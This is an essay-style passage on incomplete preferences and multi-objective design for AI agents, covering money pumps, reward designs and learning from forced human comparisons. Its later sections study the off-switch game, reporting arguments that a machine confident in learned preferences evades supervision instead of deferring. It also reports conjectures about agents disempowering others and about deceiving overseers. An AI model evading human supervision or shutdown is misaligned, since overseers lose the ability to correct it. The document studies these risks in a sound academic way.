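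He also proves that if options fall into groups, with all options comparable within a group and none comparable across groups, at least one option from each group stays open. The care-planning system doesn't meet this condition, because a plan at (1,1) is comparable with both A and B, which aren't comparable with each other. So only the simpler guarantee covers it, and that guarantee may not last. If a new treatment scored (10,4) and the system chose B+ instead, A+ would be ruled out from then on.

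### Pressure on artificial agents

Even if a money pump would work against an agent with incomplete preferences, developers may not bother to prevent it. In a 2025 paper on this argument, the philosopher Adam Bales accepts that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid every possible form of exploitation.

He points out that some successful institutions are exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when each member's preferences are transitive. If three members rank options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, so if cycles were harmful enough in practice, boards would presumably have stopped voting this way.

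Protection from money pumps is useful only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can supply the right offers. Such a person may also have easier methods, such as giving the agent false information or profiting from knowing more than it does, and complete preferences don't protect against either. Making an agent's choices fit expected utility theory in every situation also takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and the calculations become intractable if the model of the world is detailed enough. Bales thinks competition will push AI systems towards conforming to expected utility theory, especially in situations they often meet, but probably not all the way.

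He also warns that "acts as if it maximises expected utility" means little unless we restrict what the utility function can be about. Suppose someone pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Her preferences seem cyclic, but we can also describe her as maximising a utility function that values bananas most at the first swap, carrots at the second and apples at the third. Once we had seen what an agent with gaps in its preferences did, we could construct a utility function for it in the same way. The claim that AI systems will have complete preferences therefore has content only if we fix the options in advance, such as the care plans and their scores.

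Some pressure towards completeness is unrelated to exploitation. For any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, developers could build a similar agent without them, and it would often be simpler. An agent that uses a fixed weight needs one extra number, whereas one that chooses by dominance needs foresight and a record of the options it has refused. An agent with gaps also has no strong reason to resist having them filled. If someone gave it a weight of 0.5, its later choices would never go against any strict preference it has now. It may therefore not act to preserve its gaps, which Thornley regards as an unsolved problem for anyone who wants an agent to keep them.

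## Designing agents that pursue several objectives

Most artificial agents have no preferential gaps, because their designers combine the objectives into one number before training begins. Designers usually train agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a single number that the agent receives after each action.

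### Rewards with several parts

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a version in which the reward is a vector, a list with one number for each objective. The agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action has some probability of leading to each next state. A *policy* specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected total of its reward vectors, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1:

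**V** = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

Suppose a plan gives a patient 0.8 on health and 0.2 on autonomy every month, and γ is 0.9. The totals are 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 and 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, which are the scores of plan A.

With only one objective, these values put all policies in a single order. With two or more, they give only a partial order, as with the care plans' scores, so designers have to decide how the agent should choose. There are four common designs.

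### A weighted sum

The simplest design gives each objective a weight. After each action, the program multiplies the reward for each objective by its weight and adds the results, and the agent learns from the total as if it had only one objective. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, plan A earns a weighted reward of 0.62 a month, or 6.2 overall.

This ranking is complete and satisfies all four axioms. Its main limitation is that no weight makes C the top choice when A and B are available, which rules out some compromises.

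Engineers usually set the trade-off between an agent's objectives. According to Hayes and colleagues, the engineers guess how to weight the rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights until its behaviour is acceptable. They may never try the weights that would have worked best, and the effect of a weight is hard to predict, since doubling the reward for power output, for example, doesn't make a power station produce twice as much.

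Combining objectives into a single number also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, its designers may learn only that swerving would have lowered its expected reward by 3.451. With separate objectives, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made the robot 0.5% more likely to hit the dog. They could then work out whether the robot had overestimated the danger to the dog or given the dog's safety too much weight.

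### A minimum on each objective

A non-linear rule can make the value of an extra point depend on how many points a plan already has. Suppose the clinic requires a score of at least 3 on each objective and chooses the qualifying plan with the best health score. Given plans A, B and C, it would choose C, because A scores only 2 on autonomy and B scores only 2 on health.

Training such an agent is harder because whether it should favour autonomy this month depends on how much the patient has had so far, so the program can't score each month separately. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. This split generally fails for non-linear rules, so the agent may have to track its past rewards.

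Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that constraints of this kind can break both independence and continuity. The care plans show how:

- *Independence.* The rule prefers C at (4,4) to A at (8,2), because A doesn't qualify. If we mix each equally with B+ at (3,9), the mixture with C scores (3.5,6.5) and the mixture with A scores (5.5,5.5). Both now qualify, so the rule prefers the mixture with A.
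- *Continuity.* The rule prefers A+ at (9,3) to C, and C to A. But any chance of A, however small, brings the expected autonomy score of a lottery between A+ and A below 3. No such lottery is exactly as good as C.

The rule doesn't rank plans that miss a minimum, even when one is better on both objectives, as A is than A−. The designers therefore need a further rule if every plan might miss a minimum. Whoever picks the minimums also sets the trade-off, which changes abruptly at the minimum for autonomy. Just below that minimum, a tiny gain in autonomy matters more than any gain in health, but above it, extra autonomy counts for nothing.

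### A lexicographic order

A *lexicographic* order ranks the objectives by priority and uses a lower objective only to break ties on the higher ones. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. For every objective, the agent estimates how much future reward each action would bring. It then chooses as follows:

1. Start with all the available actions.
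2. Find the highest estimate for the top objective, and discard every action that falls short of it by more than a fixed tolerance.
3. Repeat with the next objective, using only the actions that remain.
4. When the objectives run out, choose at random among the actions that are left.

Estimates learned from experience almost never tie exactly, so without a tolerance the lower objectives would hardly ever count.

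Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest true difference between two actions. Designers usually can't know this difference in advance. But whatever the tolerance, the agent's eventual loss on the top objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most one point.

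A large tolerance can make the agent's choices cyclic. Suppose the agent puts health first with a tolerance of 1, and three plans score (8,2), (7.2,4) and (6.4,6) on health and autonomy. The agent chooses the second over the first and the third over the second, because the health scores in each pair are within the tolerance and the chosen plan scores higher on autonomy. But it chooses the first over the third, because their health scores differ by 1.6.

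Without a tolerance, the order is transitive and complete. With health first, it ranks the six care plans A+, A, A−, C, B+, B. But it violates continuity. The agent prefers a plan at (8,3) to plan A at (8,2), and prefers both to a plan at (0,0). If the plan at (8,3) carries any chance of (0,0), even one in a million, its expected health score falls below 8 and the agent prefers A. So no lottery between the plans at (8,3) and (0,0) is exactly as good as A.

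An agent's preferences can be complete even if no single utility function represents them. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner extended expected utility theory to utilities with several dimensions by dropping the continuity axiom.

Whoever ranks the objectives sets an extreme trade-off. If health ranks above autonomy, the smallest gain in health outweighs any loss of autonomy. Such a strict ranking makes more sense when safety comes first, because a lexicographic agent then makes itself as safe as it can. A designer who instead sets a minimum level of safety has to know what level is achievable, and the agent has no reason to exceed it. Skalse and colleagues warn, however, that their algorithms don't guarantee safety while the agent is still learning. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon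 (2025) suggest giving a language model's system prompt strict priority over its users' prompts, and giving instructions to shut down the same priority.

### A set of undominated policies

The designers can also leave the trade-off to a person. The program computes every policy that no other policy dominates, a set called the *Pareto front*, and that person chooses one. If the available plans are A+, B+ and C, all three are on the front.

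The front can be too large to compute, so designers often compute only the policies that are best at some weight, here A+ and B+. This smaller set is enough if the user's preferences fit a weighted sum. It is also enough if the agent may choose between policies at random and only average results matter, since an even mixture of A+ and B+ averages (6,6), which dominates C.

Hayes and colleagues recommend this approach when the user's preferences are unknown or may change. In one of their examples, several groups with conflicting interests depend on a reservoir, and a local council picks a policy after seeing how each would affect flooding, irrigation and power. If its priorities change, the council can switch to another policy without retraining. When the set of policies is too large to look through, a program can estimate the user's preferences by asking her to compare a few of them.

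They also criticise researchers who treat each objective as a separate agent and let these agents vote or bargain, because the result may not be a trade-off that the user wants. The committee model of incomplete preferences has the same problem. A contract between the health member and the autonomy member would set an exchange rate between health and autonomy, but that rate might not be the patient's own.

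| Design | Is the ranking complete? | Who sets the trade-off | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Whoever picks the weights | None |
| Minimum on each objective | Only with an extra rule for plans that miss a minimum | Whoever picks the minimums | Independence, continuity |
| Lexicographic order | Yes | Whoever orders the objectives | Continuity |
| Undominated set | No | The person who picks a policy | Completeness, continuity |

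Only the last design uses an incomplete ranking, which the program uses to build the set. Once the person has chosen a policy, the agent only carries it out.

### Average results and average scores

With any non-linear rule, designers must also decide whether to average the outcomes before applying the rule, or apply the rule to each outcome and then average the results. Suppose the clinic judges outcomes by the lower of the two scores, and gives half its patients plan A and the other half plan B. The average outcome is (5,5), so averaging first gives 5. Each patient's lower score is 2, so applying the rule first gives 2.

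| Policy | Lower score of the average result | Average of the patients' lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Half on A, half on B | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone on C | 4 | 4 |

The clinic will split its patients between A and B if it averages their outcomes and then scores the average, but it will give everyone C if it scores each patient's outcome and then averages the scores. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. The two criteria always rank the options the same way when the score is a weighted sum of the objectives.

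The right criterion depends on who experiences the results. A commuter whose employer doesn't mind occasional lateness can judge a route by its average over many days, but one who is fined each time she is late has to judge each day separately. A patient usually goes through a treatment once, so she doesn't benefit from a good average across other patients. The average would matter to a patient who alternated monthly between A and B, because her own totals would be about (5.2,4.8).

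The worst-score rule violates independence when the clinic applies it to average results. If the clinic scores each patient before averaging, it maximises expected utility, with the lower score as the utility. This second criterion is harder to use in practice because the agent must keep track of what each patient has already received. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues described it as badly understudied in reinforcement learning.

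### Whether one reward number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues propose in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social intelligence to keep other squirrels away. They say a single reward number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and treat methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

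In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the single number is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They argue that weighted sums can't reach compromises like C, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order.

The argument about compromises is weaker than it looks, because a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The clinic could reward the agent only at the end of treatment, by an amount equal to the lower of the patient's two totals. An agent trained on this reward would choose C over A and B.

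The argument about lexicographic orders is stronger, but it has a partial answer. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, giving health a weight of 11 and autonomy a weight of 1 reproduces the order exactly, because one point of health then outweighs ten of autonomy. This works when outcomes are certain but fails for lotteries, because their expected health scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

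Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and although some brain regions seem to represent value on a common scale, food has a higher value on that scale when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against representing an agent's objectives with a single number, since a utility function can also assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

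Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments seem better. An agent that records its objectives separately can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change. It can also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down safely or call someone. This helps only if the designers included animal safety among the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a superintelligent system might deceive the people overseeing it.

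None of this requires preferential gaps. The agent they recommend still uses a utility function, or some similar mechanism, to make trade-offs while it runs. They want designers to keep the objectives separate, which is compatible with ranking every pair of options.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper. Sutton's hypothesis is that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Their claim is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing reward. Anyone who thinks that some goals involve gaps has to reject Sutton's hypothesis but could still accept their claim.

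Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which assumptions the reward hypothesis requires. They represent a goal as preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions). If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility function over histories exists. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility when that step is added to the history.

This reward may depend on everything that has happened. To get one that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the agent prefers one continuation to another. The axiom says that putting the same step in front of both may only multiply the strength of that preference by a fixed factor, which can differ from step to step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward *r* and discount factor γ give

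*u*(step, then history) = *r*(step) + γ(step) · *u*(history)

The result holds in both directions, so an agent with preferential gaps can't be maximising any reward of this kind. But the theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is not an argument for completeness, and Bowling and colleagues themselves mention Aumann's work on dropping the axiom.

If completeness fails, the multi-utility theorem suggests that designers could replace the single reward with a separate reward for each utility function in the set. The care-planning system already works this way, with health and autonomy as its two rewards.

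A goal can also fail to fit a reward when the preferences behind it have no gaps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action, and gives an efficient way to identify them. Suppose a clinic wants its two wards to use different plans so that it can compare them, and doesn't mind which ward gets which. A reward that scores each ward separately can't express this. If it makes both plans equally good for each ward, it also permits giving both wards the same plan. The clinic's preferences are complete, but they violate temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues report that richer descriptions of the agent's state can solve this problem, though they wouldn't fill a gap in preferences.

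### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes at all. He starts from theorems in population ethics showing that no such ranking satisfies several plausible conditions at once. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a cycle among four possible worlds:

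| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small number of people with welfare of 100 |
| 2 | The same people at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in World 2, all at 3 |

- World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because everyone in World 1 gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
- World 3 is at least as good as World 2, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone gains.
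- World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone gains.
- World 1 is at least as good as World 4, because its people have excellent lives and those in World 4 have lives barely worth living.

A complete and transitive ranking must contradict at least one of these judgements, even if the system learns the ranking from people.

Eckersley's first alternative is a partial order, in which the system can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the pairs compared in any such cycle unranked. If it left only Worlds 1 and 4 unranked, the other three judgements would still make World 4 better than World 1 by transitivity.

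His second alternative is to give the system probabilities over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/4 or more. For a cycle of *n* judgements, this minimum is 1/*n*.

Assigning probabilities to possible rankings of the options makes it easier for a system to act. It could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. But it has to compare all the options together, because choosing the likelier winner from each pair can lead it in a circle. Suppose four judgements form a cycle: A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. If the system gives equal probability to four rankings, each of which violates a different judgement, then every judgement has a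 75% chance of being correct, and the pairwise choices follow the cycle. Majority votes on a company board can form a cycle in the same way.

Some philosophers avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the judgements, often the last. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while experts and the public disagree. Their disagreement is a good reason for caution about what designers assume, but a complete ranking may still be correct. A critic can also object that leaving a gap in the ranking doesn't respect these judgements, because someone who is sure that World 3 is at least as good as World 2 will think a system that doesn't rank them is mistaken.

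How far the argument extends is also unclear. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. But a weighted sum ranks the care plans without cycles and never ranks a dominated plan above the one that dominates it. The case for a gap between A and B therefore depends on the missing exchange rate, not on an impossibility theorem.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and gaps in an agent's preferences seem unlikely to make the second true on their own. For example, if a larger budget would let the care-planning system improve both health and autonomy, the system would strictly prefer the larger budget, whatever the exchange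 rate between health and autonomy.

### Training language models for several objectives

Developers commonly train language models by fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then training the language model to score well on it. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that this commits the model to a single average preference that the developer has chosen. Researchers who want to balance several objectives often use a separate reward model for each and then combine the scores into a single weighted sum. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for example, starts from a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with weights that add up to 1.

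*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how developers might choose a weight. It trains a search agent on the quality of its answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times its progress in finding relevant documents, also from 0 to 1. A perfect answer earns at least 1 and a completely wrong one at most 0.25, so progress can never reverse their order. But it can reverse the order of answers closer in quality, since an answer that scores 0.3 with full progress earns 0.55, more than an answer that scores 0.5 with none. Before settling on 0.25, the researchers tested several weights on 3,840 saved runs to see how often such reversals happened.

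Another line of work changes when the objectives are combined. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. With several objectives, developers usually add the rewards first. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this discards information, since responses with the same total get the same training signal even if their scores on the individual objectives differ. *GDPO* (2026) rescales the scores on each objective within the group before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average score on that objective from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are.

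Suppose three responses recommend plans A, B and A−, and both objectives have equal weight:

| Response | Scores | Signal if we add first | Signal if we rescale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8,2) | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| B | (2,8) | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| A− | (7,1) | −1.41 | −0.35 |

Rescaling gives A and B different signals, but it doesn't create a preferential gap between them. It favours A because the health scores in this group happen to be less spread out, so each point of health counts for more. If the third response had recommended B− at (1,7), the signals for A and B would have swapped. The method therefore still uses an exchange rate, which depends on the responses the model happened to produce. *GDPO* reports better results on tasks such as tool use, where the model has to get both the answer and the format right. An arbitrary exchange rate matters less in these tasks because one response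 can do well on both.

Other researchers let users, rather than developers, set the trade-off. Training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of computation, since three objectives with weights in steps of a tenth give 66 combinations. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) and *One Model for All* each describe a single model that takes the user's priorities as an input. This comes close to offering the whole set of undominated policies. But at any one setting the model follows a complete ranking, and training on weighted sums reaches only the responses that are best at some weight.

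*Beyond Compromise* (2026) keeps the objectives separate for longer. For each word or part of a word the model produces, it estimates the gain or loss on every objective, then groups the objectives by whether they gain or lose. This identifies conflicts that a total would hide, although training must still push the model one way or the other.

Two recent methods start from partial orders. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) accepts incomplete rankings of responses but represents them as a series of classes, with all the responses in a class tied. These classes can't preserve the gaps in the care-planning example, where B has a gap with both A+ and A. B would have to share a class with each of them, which would make A+ and A tied.

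*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) comes closer. It uses several verifiers, which are automatic checks on a response, and ranks one response above another only by dominance. Training raises the probability of this partial order, calculated as the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. For A+, A and B there are three such rankings, because A+ must come before A and B can go anywhere. Under the probability model the paper uses, their sum equals the chance that A+ ranks above A, whatever score B has. The model therefore learns nothing from this comparison about where B belongs, which is how training should treat a gap. But the model still gives each response a single score, so it will rank B somewhere that the training data didn't determine.

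None of these methods produces a model whose own ranking has gaps, but something like a gap may arise anyway. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that several consistent rankings predicted language models' choices better than one ranking with random errors. These rankings resemble a set of utility functions, but a model that follows a different ranking on each occasion isn't applying the unanimity rule, and it could still move from A to B and then to A−.

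Models also differ in whether they recognise gaps in someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a partial ranking and asked about pairs that the ranking left unordered. When they could answer in their own words, GPT-5.2 reliably acknowledged that the pair was incomparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often as the number of stated comparisons grew, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did, with its rate falling to 0% at 150 comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the result matters for any design in which a language model reports a user's preferences to another system, because a model that fails this test would report a trade-off that the user never gave.

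## Learning from forced comparisons

Developers often can't write down exactly what people want, so they have a machine infer it from people's choices. They usually show a person two options and ask which is better. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, she normally can't answer that the two are incomparable. If she has a preferential gap, she must pick one anyway, and the machine records a preference she doesn't have.

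### From choices to scores

A *reward model* is a program that gives every option a score. To fit one, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. A common one is the logistic rule:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(Y) − *r*(X)))

Here *r* is the score and P(X over Y) is the chance that a person chooses X over Y. Options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option with a one-point lead is chosen 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead 95%. Developers adjust the scores until the rule makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the machine to produce options that score well.

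The rule treats any choice of the lower-scoring option as noise, which can distort the ranking when the real cause is a gap in the person's preferences. Suppose a patient compares three care plans, A+ at (9,3), A at (8,2) and B at (2,8), and chooses 100 times between each pair. She always chooses A+ over A, chooses A+ over B 80 times, and chooses B over A 50 times. When every pair comes up equally often, the logistic rule ranks options by their total wins, which are 180 for A+, 70 for B and 50 for A, so it puts B above A. It predicts that she will choose B over A about 58% of the time, although she did so only 50% of the time. If the developers had included B+ instead of A+, A would have ranked above B.

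A wrong assumption about how people choose can also lead to a wrong reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she chooses the route that goes left. A program built on the assumption that her beliefs are correct will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by fitting both the reward for each step and the person's estimate of what will happen afterwards, so that her mistake affects only the estimate. But because they take it as an axiom that some reward function expresses her preferences, their method can't detect that her goals leave two options unranked.

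Collecting more answers doesn't help much. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists biases that don't shrink as the sample grows, including a tendency to pick the first or last item shown. This tendency could easily decide a choice between options a person can't compare. Developers can show each pair in both orders, but the bias then splits the answers between the two options, which looks like indifference.

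Rodemann and colleagues recommend building systems on explicit axioms instead of observed behaviour, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. This advice is less useful for completeness, since Aumann doubted both that people's preferences are complete and that rationality requires them to be.

### How a gap comes to look like noise

Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utilities and must choose between options she can't compare. She combines the utilities with a weight, but the weight varies from one choice to the next. It follows a beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1, with mean *t* and strength *s*. The greater the strength, the less the weight varies. When *s* is large, the chance that she chooses X over Y is approximately

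P(X over Y) = Φ( *m* / (τ · |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ), where τ = √(*t*(1−*t*)/*s*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are X's leads over Y on the two utilities, and *m* = *t* · *d*₁ + (1−*t*) · *d*₂ is its lead at the mean weight. Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose the mean weight on health is 0.5 and the strength is 25, so τ = √(0.25/25) = 0.1. A+ leads B by 7 on health and trails it by 5 on autonomy, so its lead at the mean weight is 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 1. The formula then gives Φ(1/(0.1 × 12)) = Φ(0.83), or about an 80% chance that she chooses A+. This is the probability that her weight on health is above 5/12, where the two options tie.

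| Comparison | Lead on health | Lead on autonomy | Lead at the mean weight | How often she chooses the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always |
| A and C | 4 | −2 | 1 | 95% |
| A+ and B | 7 | −5 | 1 | 80% |
| A and B | 6 | −6 | 0 | 50% |

She always chooses A+ over A because it is one point better at every weight. (The formula divides by zero here, but the chance approaches 1 as the two leads become equal.)

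To an observer, this person looks like someone who maximises the average of the two scores but makes mistakes. Her choice of B over A+ is not a mistake, though, because her preferences allow either option. Her gap between A and B looks like indifference, and her gap between A and C, which scores (4,4), looks like a strict preference because she chooses A 95% of the time.

The first three rows of the table show a way to detect the gaps. If she had a single utility and the same amount of noise in every choice, she would choose options with equal leads equally often. Here, she chooses the option with a one-point lead 100%, 95% or 80% of the time, depending on how sharply the two objectives conflict.

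This is only one model of how people settle such choices. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment supports the general idea, since participants violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose. But someone who filled every gap in her preferences with the same fixed weight would show no noise, and her choices would look exactly like those of a person with complete preferences.

### When a machine defers to a person

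Benavoli and colleagues then ask how forced comparisons affect a machine's willingness to accept supervision. They build on the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A machine has a proposal that would change the status quo, and it can do one of three things:

- *Act*, by carrying out the proposal.
- *Do nothing*, which keeps the status quo.
- *Defer* to a person, who either allows the proposal or switches the machine off, which also keeps the status quo.

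The machine's only aim is to maximize the person's utility, which it has to learn from her earlier choices. Suppose it is certain that A+ is worth 6 to a patient and that her current plan, B, is worth 5. From her record, it expects her to choose A+ only 80% of the time. Choosing A+ for her is worth 6, while letting her choose is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8, so the machine chooses A+ without asking her.

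A machine that is uncertain what a person prefers has a reason to ask her. Suppose it thinks a proposal is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2 to her, and her current plan is worth 5. Carrying out the proposal without asking is worth 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 5. If the machine defers by letting her decide, and she makes no errors, she will allow the proposal only when it is worth 6, so deferring is worth 5.5 on average. Deferring remains the best choice as long as she errs less than a quarter of the time.

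The table gives the general results. In the last column, the person has several utilities and can report that options are incomparable. The machine then compares its actions by dominance.

| Does the person make errors? | Is the machine certain of her utilities? | Deferring, with one utility | Deferring, with several utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Ties with the best alternative | Never dominated |
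| Yes | Yes | Never best | Always dominated |
| No | No | Always best | Never dominated |
| Yes | No | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Forced comparisons matter because they can move a person from the first row to the second. The patient who chooses A+ over B 80% of the time may have a gap in their preferences and be making no errors. But the machine counts each choice of B as a one-point loss and acts on its own to prevent it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a machine that is certain of what it has learned from such data will always evade supervision. They argue that developers must therefore let people say when options are incomparable.

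The conclusion depends on the machine's certainty as well as on the forced comparisons. A machine that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems to make errors. In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave a machine 30 noisy comparisons and tried four ways of estimating the person's utility. The machine never deferred when it used only its best estimate, but it sometimes deferred under each of the three methods that represented uncertainty. The simulated people all had complete preferences, so the simulations support the argument for uncertainty but don't test the argument about gaps in preferences.

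### Whether reporting gaps restores deference

For several utilities, the results show only that deferring is never dominated, which means that the machine may defer, not that it must. Suppose the machine is certain that A+ scores (9,3) and the patient's current plan, B, scores (2,8). In the model, a person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so deferring leads to B and acting leads to A+. Neither dominates the other, and the results don't require the machine to ask. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine takes no action in such cases, but designers would have to add that as a further rule.

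The result in the third row also seems to fail for people with gaps. Suppose the machine considers two cases equally likely:

| | Proposal | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (9,3) | (2,8) |
| Case 2 | (3,9) | (8,2) |

The patient knows which case she is in and makes no errors. The proposal doesn't dominate her current plan in either case, so if the machine asks, she will keep the current plan. Deferring therefore has expected scores of (5,5), while acting has (6,6), so acting dominates deferring.

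These are the same numbers as in the opaque sweetening problem. The proof assumes that deferring secures the better score on each objective, which isn't true if the person keeps the status quo at every gap. The result does hold if the machine is sure that one option dominates the other but doesn't know which, though the person then has no gap to report.

Someone who accepts Hare's recognition principle could deny that the machine must act here, because the machine's information establishes that the patient won't prefer the proposal in either case. But a machine that ranks lotteries by their expected scores would act anyway.

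The second row needs a qualification too. If a patient with noisy judgement is equally likely to choose A+ or B, deferring has expected scores of (5.5,5.5), which neither plan dominates. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply when one option is strictly better than the other. Letting people report gaps is worthwhile because it removes the false impression that they are making errors. If designers also want the machine to ask before it settles a gap, they will have to require it directly.

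### Recording gaps in the data

The simplest remedy is to add an answer such as "I can't compare these". Benavoli and colleagues show how a program could learn from that answer. They simulate a person with two utilities who may keep both options in a pair. She chooses an option with utilities (9.47, 3.05) over one with (7.25, 1.79), because the first is better on both. She keeps both options when the alternative has utilities (9.1, 8.88), because each is better on one. From 100 choices among 60 options, the program recovers two utilities that fit her choices.

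The demonstration was easier than a real application would be. The program used two utilities because the simulated person had two, but developers rarely know how many considerations a real person has in mind. The program also learned only how each utility orders the options, so developers would also have to ask about lotteries before a machine could choose between uncertain treatments.

A person may also keep both options because she can't tell two similar ones apart. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone with one utility who chooses only when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. If her utility is the average of the two scores and the threshold is two points, she can't tell A from B, or A+ from A, although A+ is better than A on both objectives. A person with two utilities and a gap between A and B would always choose A+ over A. Developers could therefore include some pairs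 in which one option is slightly better on every objective, to find out why a person keeps both options.

People might also answer "incomparable" to avoid effort or a sensitive question. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in their game does best by answering honestly, because the machine works only for her. The proof doesn't cover someone who is paid to compare answers for other people. That person may lose nothing by calling every difficult pair incomparable.

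Recording people's reasons could help with some gaps. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preference rankings don't show why people hold them. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They propose "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and how their values support one another. With such a model, an assistant might learn that a patient who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

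This could close a gap that exists only because nobody has asked the patient what she means by health. If she understands both plans and still can't rank them, knowing her reasons won't establish how much of one benefit she would trade for another. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Handing hard choices to people

A machine could act when one option is better at every admissible weight and consult the person when the better option depends on the weight. Chang's account of commitment gives a reason to consult the person even if the machine can predict their choice, because a machine that picks for them, using a weight estimated from their past choices, takes away their chance to commit. This reason is much stronger for a choice about their medical care than for a choice between two similar emails to send.

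Benavoli and colleagues expect machines that learn several utilities to defer more often, because several are harder to estimate than one. Under pure dominance, the number of objectives makes this worse. If scores on different objectives are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two random options dominates the other is 2/2ᵏ for *k* objectives:

| Objectives | Pairs in which one option dominates | Pairs that leave a gap |
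|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
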